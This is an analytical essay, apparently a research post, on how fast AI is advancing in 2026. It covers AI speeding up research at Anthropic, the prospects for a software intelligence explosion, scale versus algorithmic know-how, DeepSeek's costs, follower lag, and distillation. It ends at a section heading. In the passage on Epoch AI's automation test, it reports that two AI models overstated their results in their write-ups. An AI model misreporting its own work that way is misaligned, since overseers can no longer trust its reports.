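METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Others can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR was confident, though, that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

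Doubling the pace of overall progress would take a much larger increase in research labor. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, so effective compute grows 50-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing 50 × 50, or 2,500-fold, a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, efficiency has to grow 500-fold, which is 2.7 times as fast as before on the same scale.

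*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of two to three for this step. If labor and compute matter equally for finding better methods, and research compute grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra then adjusts for good ideas getting harder to find and gets about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup, about twelvefold, from the company's internal models, though people aren't very good at judging their own speedup.

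Cotra's calculation assumes an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the weights above, extra labor alone could speed up the search for better methods at most 2.2-fold, so most of Cotra's range would be impossible. If METR's finding is right and AI is the main cause, then either labor can replace compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic's research compute also grew faster than before.

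Tadepalli argues for the second explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but research compute is a different quantity. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip that tests their ideas becomes more valuable, so a sensible company will buy more research compute or take it from other uses. If AI doubles research labor and Anthropic doubles research compute in response, Greenblatt's formula multiplies progress by 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of that increase and research compute for 45%. If these two explain the 80% that METR credited to AI, then AI's own share is 44% and research compute's is 36%.

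The argument is plausible, but Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company may not have been able to add chips in proportion. It would have had to find them in a tight market or take more and more of them from training and paying customers. Figures on total spending don't settle whether it did. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending grew enormously but at a fairly steady rate, which can't explain why progress sped up unless research was also taking a larger share of the compute than before.

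Dividing the credit at all is also a little misleading. In Tadepalli's story, Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, so without AI there would have been no extra research compute either. Someone deciding whether to restrict compute would learn more by asking what would have happened if the company had doubled its research labor and kept research compute on its old path. Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of 2^0.55, or about 1.5 times instead of two, so holding back research compute would have removed about half of the acceleration.

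### Research with a fixed stock of chips

Some people expect a much larger effect once AI can do all of the research. In a "software intelligence explosion," better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms, and progress would keep speeding up even if nobody built another chip. If that happened, a government that stopped a lab from getting more chips would have acted too late.

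Whether algorithmic progress would accelerate once AI systems do the research depends on a number economists call r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, improvements arrive faster and faster. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI systems improve, and progress slows. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

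Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. If part of that efficiency growth came from using scale-dependent methods in larger training runs, the estimate is too high for a world where training runs stay the same size.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the correction is small. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it should run the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5. The two figures are fairly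 close because compute only tripled. A comparison with the LSTMs of 2012 is much more distorted, since compute has grown by many orders of magnitude since then.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the work of Gundlach and colleagues rules out an intelligence explosion. But a drop from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so a drag of that size could decide whether an explosion happens. Davidson asks AI companies to publish measurements to replace the invented numbers. Until they do, nobody outside the companies can say how large the drag is.

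Ho points to an error in the other direction, which is that many estimates of r assume efficiency improves threefold a year. His guess of tenfold would raise r considerably. He still expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at only about 15%. Davidson's correction also covers only the size of training runs. A lab's need for compute to run experiments is a separate obstacle, and if the elasticity is well below 1, it would stop an explosion whatever the value of r.

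AI also has to be able to do the research. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

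This is only one task, and AI could still speed up a lab a great deal by writing code and running experiments that people designed, so the result is compatible with METR's. But it suggests that good ideas were still scarce in late 2026, and that giving more compute to a model with poor ideas achieves little. If AI gets better at choosing what to try, compute should become more of a constraint. Anthropic seems to expect this too. In its scenario of full self-improvement, only compute limits the pace, according to the news site The Decoder.

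Tadepalli sees the importance of research compute as a reason to regulate it, and Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a detailed plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would publish audited figures for how they use their chips, then limit the share that goes to making models more capable. The hypothetical company in their example uses 64% of its compute for this purpose and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the first share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

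Under the formulas above, cutting research compute from 64% of a company's chips to 15%, with research labor unchanged, would slow algorithmic progress to 52% of its old pace if the elasticity is 1, and to 40% if it is 0.5. Either would be a large slowdown, though the company would still improve its methods. The cap would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on chip sales. Experiments and customer queries can run on the same machines, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

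## Do the best models lead because of scale or because of know-how?

A lab that spends most of its compute on experiments should end up with methods its rivals lack. A skilled team with fewer chips might overtake it if those methods are why it leads, but is much less likely to if it leads because it trains bigger models. Two sources from 2026 seem to disagree about which explains the lead. Three researchers at MIT attribute most of the best models' performance to scale, while Anthropic's chief science officer credits better algorithms.

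### The case for scale

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. Their equation is

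ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + β × log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and keeps rising as the score approaches 100%. The constant β0 sets the starting level. The term δ is the same for all models from the same period, so it stands for methods the whole field shares. The term ν is the same for all models from one company and stands for its "secret sauce," such as better data or engineering. The term ε is the remainder for each individual model.

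The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would lift a score from 50% to 69%, and another tenfold increase would lift it to 83%.

Dividing any other term by β converts it into an amount of compute. δ rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 therefore had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute. That is a little over threefold a year, near the low end of the plausible range for algorithmic efficiency.

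Companies differ by more than that in how efficiently they use compute. Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varies a lot within companies. After adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

But compute varied even more. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored highest in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest in the last. GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute, according to the paper's figures. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarize as 80–90%. Such percentages depend on the baseline, so the change from one model to the other is more informative. The researchers did the same calculation for the smallest models from major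 developers that scored at least 15%.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the top, compute alone accounts for more than 100% of the gain. At the 15% level, the compute required fell fiftyfold, and shared methods and company methods contributed about equally to that reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

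The result for the best models is weaker than it appears. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with more than ten times the compute of Llama 2, so Llama 2 was not really the frontier that year. The 5,000-fold increase therefore partly compares a smaller developer's budget with a larger one's. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states, they grew only about thirteenfold in that time.

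The effect of compute is also weaker among large models. For the 61 larger models from major developers, β is 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds, about two-thirds of the gain. Shared progress is then equivalent to a 51-fold increase in compute (roughly tenfold a year) instead of a 7.5-fold increase. The sample is small, but these models matter most for a claim about the frontier.

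### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same that day and added that many of the models took considerably less.

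According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If it covered only pretraining, Anthropic might have kept that stage below 10^26 FLOP and used far more compute for reinforcement learning.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, also reports Kaplan's prediction that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

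Kaplan and McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and "most" leaves room for important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models but lowered that figure after the disclosure, so at least one careful outside estimate had probably been too high.

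Anthropic also has reasons to favor this account. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges that Anthropic can't see their figures. The disclosure also supports the company's case for lower legal thresholds, though McCandlish expects those to affect Anthropic more than most developers. These interests are a reason to want the compute figure for each model, though not a good reason to think the number is false.

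*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5, the model at the top of Mertens and colleagues' data, has a clearly lower loss but scores only 137. That is well behind o3, which OpenAI had improved mainly through reinforcement learning.

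This shows that pretraining a better model is not the only way to get ahead. Compute still matters, because reinforcement learning requires it and a reasoning model uses more of it for each answer.

### What happens when the compute figures are too high

Mertens and colleagues had no published compute figures for 16 of the 809 models, including GPT-4.5, so they relied on guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

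Suppose results from hundreds of small models with known compute show that each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a model's score. One year's best model uses 10^24 FLOP and scores 31%, which is −0.8 in log-odds. A later one uses 10^26 FLOP and scores 83%, which is 1.6. The gain is 2.4, of which the hundredfold increase in compute explains 1.6. The remaining 0.8 comes from better methods, so compute explains two-thirds of the gain.

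Now suppose the second lab keeps its compute secret and an outsider guesses 10^27 FLOP. The outsider would conclude that compute grew a thousandfold, which accounts for the whole gain of 2.4 (3 × 0.8), and that better methods added nothing. In fact, better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute, but the outsider overestimated compute tenfold and so credited their entire contribution to scale.

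If the outsider made the same mistake for every model from that lab, the error would go into ν, and the lab would look ten times less efficient than it is. Errors can also make compute look less important than it is. Random mistakes in both directions would weaken the measured relationship between compute and scores, which may be one reason β is lower among the large models.

The paper's figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27) FLOP, looks too high. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and rents for around $2 an hour, so the run would have cost about $5.6 billion. That is about eleven times Epoch AI's estimate of the total cost of the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models in 2024.

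If GPT-4.5 had taken a tenth of the listed compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 out of 2.5. Also using the lower β for large models would bring it down to 1.3, about half of the total. The lower compute figure would also bring the odd −1.3 in the table closer to zero. That number implies that GPT-4.5 was remarkably inefficient for an OpenAI model. Maybe it was, but an inflated compute figure would produce the same result.

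Mertens and colleagues anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis without the guessed models. DeepSeek-V3 then had the top score, 73.2%, and compute contributed 1.5 to a gain of about 1.8, so scale still seemed to be the main driver. (The contributions in that version of their table don't add up to the gain, so it deserves less weight.)

The paper's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, also seems to be wrong. It matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those 37 billion gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute would then explain roughly 0.5 of the 1.8, and better methods would explain most of the rest.

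These corrections are rough, and a proper one would require re-estimating the whole equation. Still, 80–90% is probably too high for the frontier, perhaps by a lot.

### How far the two findings can be reconciled

Part of the disagreement comes from which kinds of model each side counts. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use when they answer. When they added ten of them back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. The study by Mertens and colleagues, which ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models from its main analysis, would miss most of that change.

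That can't be the whole explanation, because Kaplan's claim covers several years and so overlaps with the MIT data.

The results also depend on the test used. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems. There, shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, rather than 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company was 186-fold, rather than 41-fold. Scale still explained about three-quarters of performance at the frontier. Kaplan's index combines many tests, which makes it better for judging overall ability than any single test.

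But a broad index can credit algorithms with gains that come from using more compute at inference. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that letting AI agents use more compute on a task changes both their measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Figures for training compute don't include this extra compute. If this year's model thinks for ten times as long as last year's, some of its higher score comes from compute, even if both models took the same amount of compute to train.

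The two sides could agree about how good researchers are and still divide the credit differently, because the split also depends on how fast training runs grow. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, methods account for 77% of the growth in effective compute when training runs double, but a third when they grow a hundredfold. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms make up perhaps 60% to 80% of current AI progress, which is easy to believe if the largest training runs are no longer growing quickly. Even if that guess is right, larger runs could still be useful.

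Some of the credit can't be divided between scale and know-how, because some methods give a lab their full benefit only in a large run. The MIT equation leaves this out and treats a better method as worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute had become more valuable as methods improved. Their estimate of β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the uncertainty was large enough that this could be chance.

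The biggest difference is between the cost of a final training run and a company's whole budget. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million at the prices above. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than two days, based on the latest rate that You reports, which is close to $40 billion a year.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The methods that let Anthropic train a leading model cheaply may have been very expensive to find. In a regression on final training runs, those methods would count as secret sauce, even if finding them took a lot of research compute.

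### Who leads, and why

Neither finding directly explains why one lab is ahead of another. Mertens and colleagues' result for the frontier compares a 2023 model with a 2025 model, so it mostly explains why models improved over time rather than gaps between rivals at the same moment. They also estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 10, 9 and 13 times as efficient as small developers. These figures are close together, and their margins of error are too wide to rank the three companies or even to rule out that they are no more efficient than small developers.

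The MIT study supports the claim that know-how rarely makes up for an enormous gap in compute. Most of the efficiency differences it finds are factors in the tens, while the most compute-intensive 5% of models used over 1,300 times as much compute as the least intensive 5%. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the leading lab with the largest training run will have the best model. GPT-5, for example, matched Grok 4 with a much smaller run.

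Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence against that stronger claim, since the company has advanced the frontier with training runs that outsiders thought were too small. It is very weak evidence that a lab with little compute could do the same. Know-how probably determines much of the ranking among companies that can all spend billions of dollars on chips, but every company at the top so far has been able to spend that much.

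## Can a developer with a tenth of the compute keep up?

A developer that can't spend billions of dollars on chips can wait until a leading company shows that something is possible, then reproduce it with newer methods and fewer mistakes. The best-known company to do this is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. When it released cheap, capable models around the start of 2025, many people concluded that AI no longer needed so many chips.

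### What DeepSeek's cost figures include

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the V3 model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. The cost is based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. Pre-training accounts for 96% of the total.

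The number is believable for what it covers, a training run of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that the chips could have finished the run in the stated time at about 23% of their top speed, which is not extraordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas instead and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse, but it had an older design.

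DeepSeek states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training seem too few to include training the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

The figure for R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, is even smaller and covers even less. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a total of $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour: $202,000 for the trial model R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so anyone starting from nothing would have to pay for both, or about $5.9 million. The total also leaves out the older chips DeepSeek used to try the method on a smaller model first.

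In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek's total spending. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. V3's training run used about 0.6% of the 438 million chip-hours that 50,000 chips can supply in a year.

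These are an outsider's estimates, and High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading. Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute to avoid revealing how many chips it had. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for about twelve days, which doesn't support that suspicion. But even if the servers cost only a fifth of the estimate, that would still be more than fifty times the famous $5.6 million.

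The smaller figure is roughly what it would cost to train V3 once if you already had the training recipe and could rent the chips, while the larger one is closer to the cost of building and running a company that can develop that recipe.

### Going first and following

DeepSeek's main target for R1 was o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later stages of training. If the guess is right, DeepSeek reproduced the main advance with about a tenth of the compute.

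By DeepSeek's own measurements, however, R1 did not match o1 on every test. It scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for high school students, against 79.2% for o1, but it trailed o1 on PhD-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on a test of factual knowledge (30.1% against 47.0%).

Patel and colleagues argued that the catch-up was quick because the method was new. Reinforcement learning on top of an existing model gave large gains for little compute, and nobody had yet used up the easy improvements. R1's own training cost about 5% as much as V3's. They expected matching a leader to take longer once companies worked out how to spend far more on this stage.

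Other developers also followed o1 within months. Anson Ho, in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, passes on a rumor that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. He compares this with the protein model AlphaFold 2. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. Ho estimates that the team used about half as much compute. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

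In both cases the followers used less compute on the search as well as on the final run, because they already knew that the idea worked. Comparing the FLOP of two finished models leaves out the search, so going first may take much more than ten times as much total compute as following.

Followers still have to do a lot of research, though. Ho points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could simply copy the leaders, they wouldn't need to experiment so much.

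### DeepSeek since R1

DeepSeek has stayed close to the frontier, but it has also used more compute. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That works out at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, three times as much as V3. At V3's cost per operation, the run would have cost around $16 million.

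DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the best models by about three to six months in reasoning. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks open-weight models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, puts V4-Pro only 2.2 months behind, compared with 9.8 months for V3.

The smaller version, V4-Flash, is better evidence of efficiency. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3's, yet before post-training it beat the newer V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests. When allowed to reason at length, it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning, four months after GPT-5.2 came out. It did worse on knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks.

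In September DeepSeek replaced it with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many. DeepSeek claims the model beats Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports that the latest version, from October, is faster and gives shorter answers.

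DeepSeek is also no longer relying on a hedge fund's money. TMTPost's November 2026 article *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* cites foreign press reports that the company had raised 105.5 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion, in a second funding round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Some of that may go to staff or to serving customers, but it is a lot of money for a company whose success was taken as evidence that chips don't matter much.

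### Whether scarcity helps

Ho asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of their models. Ho judges each approach by whether it helps this developer more than it helps the leaders. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, the leaders still have ten times as much effective compute.

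Scarcity plausibly makes small developers more inventive, because they have to save compute and can gamble on strange ideas, since they lose less when a run fails. DeepSeek's record fits this. Patel and colleagues report that one of its inventions, multi-head latent attention, cut the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%. With a million tokens of text in context, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 did.

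Ho doubts that this is enough. Large developers can test more ideas, and some methods help only in large training runs. Transformers, the scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. This suggests that having more compute helps developers invent such methods, though Ho acknowledges that the inventors may not have needed all the compute they had.

The bigger problem for a small developer is keeping an advantage. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy any improvement almost immediately. A shortage of compute may therefore make a developer get more out of each chip without giving it a lasting lead.

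Copying also helps both sides, since researchers and ideas move in both directions. And it takes time: even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Ho thinks training on a leader's outputs favors followers most and might narrow the gap several-fold, but probably not tenfold. He concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though he admits the evidence is limited.

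This is a good argument that such a developer won't take the lead, but it doesn't establish how far behind the developer will be. If methods improve quickly enough, a permanent tenfold disadvantage in compute could leave it only a few months behind.

### The lag we should expect

Suppose a leader reaches some capability with an amount of compute C, and a follower can afford only C/R. The compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of g each year, so after t years it is C/g^t. The follower can match the leader once C/g^t has fallen to C/R, which happens when

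t = ln(R) / ln(g)

For a tenfold gap in compute, R is 10 and ln(R) is 2.30. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the lag t is 2.30/1.10, or 2.1 years. If it improves tenfold a year, t is one year. A six-month lag would require efficiency to improve 100-fold a year, which is more than even MIRI's high estimate for catch-up progress.

But the formula assumes that the follower never gets any more compute. If its training compute grows by a factor of h each year, it can afford C × h^t / R after t years, and the lag becomes

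t = ln(R) / ln(g × h)

The follower will soon be able to do a run like the one the leader has just finished, even if the leader is growing just as fast and the tenfold gap doesn't shrink.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag if the follower's compute stays the same | Lag if it doubles each year | Lag if it grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 11 months | 8 months |
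| 10× | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

The middle column is probably closest to DeepSeek's situation, since its pre-training compute rose threefold in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro, or a little over twofold a year. At that rate, and with efficiency gains of three- to tenfold a year, we should expect a developer with a tenth of the compute to be nine to fifteen months behind.

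The formula assumes that both developers have the same methods at any given time. If leaders keep their best methods secret, the follower should take longer than the formula predicts.

### The lags we observe

Most followers do better than that. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its capability index, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, with closed ones, and found that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

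*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a different index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

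Amazon is one of the largest cloud companies, so a lack of chips probably doesn't explain Ergo's longer lag. Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute for the model, or Moonshot's researchers may be better at building models. Either way, how much compute a company owns is a poor guide to how quickly it catches up.

The size of the lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that compares scores on 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This is probably because followers tune their models to the public tests. If so, the private tests give the better estimate of general ability, and eight to ten months is much closer to what the formula predicts.

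The measured gap differs between indexes for similar reasons. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) examined an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, just after its announcement in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index, which heavily weights coding and agent tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index.

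### What else shortens the lag

Part of the answer is that leaders don't put all their extra compute into the models that followers have to match. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek used about 10^25 FLOP to pre-train V4-Pro, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than about ten times that amount.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 also suggest that the compute gap between individual models is smaller than the gap between budgets. They give 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of 4.4, although both numbers are speculative. If we use 4.4 in the formula instead of ten and assume that the follower's compute doubles each year, the expected lag is six months if efficiency improves tenfold a year and ten months if it improves threefold. So we can explain a six-month lag without a 100-fold yearly gain in efficiency.

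A three-month lag is harder to explain this way. With the same 4.4-fold ratio, efficiency and the follower's compute together would have to grow about 375-fold a year. Training on the leaders' outputs and tuning for well-known tests could each account for some of the difference.

MIRI calculated its catch-up rate of up to 60-fold a year partly from how quickly followers had matched earlier models. A high rate therefore mostly describes how quickly followers catch up and doesn't explain why they can.

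Leaders also hold back their best models, which makes followers look closer than they are. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A lag measured from the announcement would leave out those six weeks. The same analysis suggests that Kimi K3 looked so strong in July because OpenAI and Anthropic had finished better models and were delaying their release.

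Even with perfect information about private models, the usual measurements would only show how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. Someone worried about a particular new ability wants to know how long followers will take to reach it, which can be longer if the leader has just made an unusually big jump. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put Kimi K3 about five months behind but predicted that Chinese models would need about eleven months from April to match Mythos Preview, or about nine if the fastest Chinese labs kept up their pace.

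That forecast may have been too pessimistic about the followers. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 in early November, and Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale. That would make the delay seven months. But Artificial Analysis's scores have tended to overrate Chinese models, so this is only weak evidence that anyone has matched Mythos Preview.

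Ho expects the leaders to gain an advantage even if the ratio of compute stays the same, because they can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. If they keep the resulting methods to themselves, followers will no longer get the same yearly gain in efficiency, and a developer with a tenth of the compute will take longer to catch up than it does now.

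## How much compute does training on a rival's outputs save?

Followers may catch up faster than expected given their compute, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A follower can also distill a rival's model, in which case the rival has already paid for the expensive part, developing the teacher. The savings can be large, but they depend on another developer having a good model and letting others use it.

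### How distillation works

The method got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A model that labels pictures gives each possible label a score, then turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for label i, q_i is its probability and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a picture of a car scores 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, "car" gets 99.7% and the other two get almost nothing. At a temperature of 5, the three get 70%, 21% and 9%. A student trained to match these softer probabilities can learn that a car looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which it could not learn from the label "car" alone. It gets more information from each picture, so it can learn from fewer.

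Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also trained to match the probabilities the large one gave each digit, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities had shown which other digits resembled a 3.

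A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so the same method works. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the probabilities from a 4-billion-parameter one. Both models come from Alibaba and share a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. But a follower usually can't do this with a rival's closed model, because the rival sells the text without the full list of probabilities for each token.

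Most people now use "distillation" to mean something simpler. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. Anson Ho points out in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI that this stretches the word's original meaning.

### Why copying an answer is cheaper than finding it

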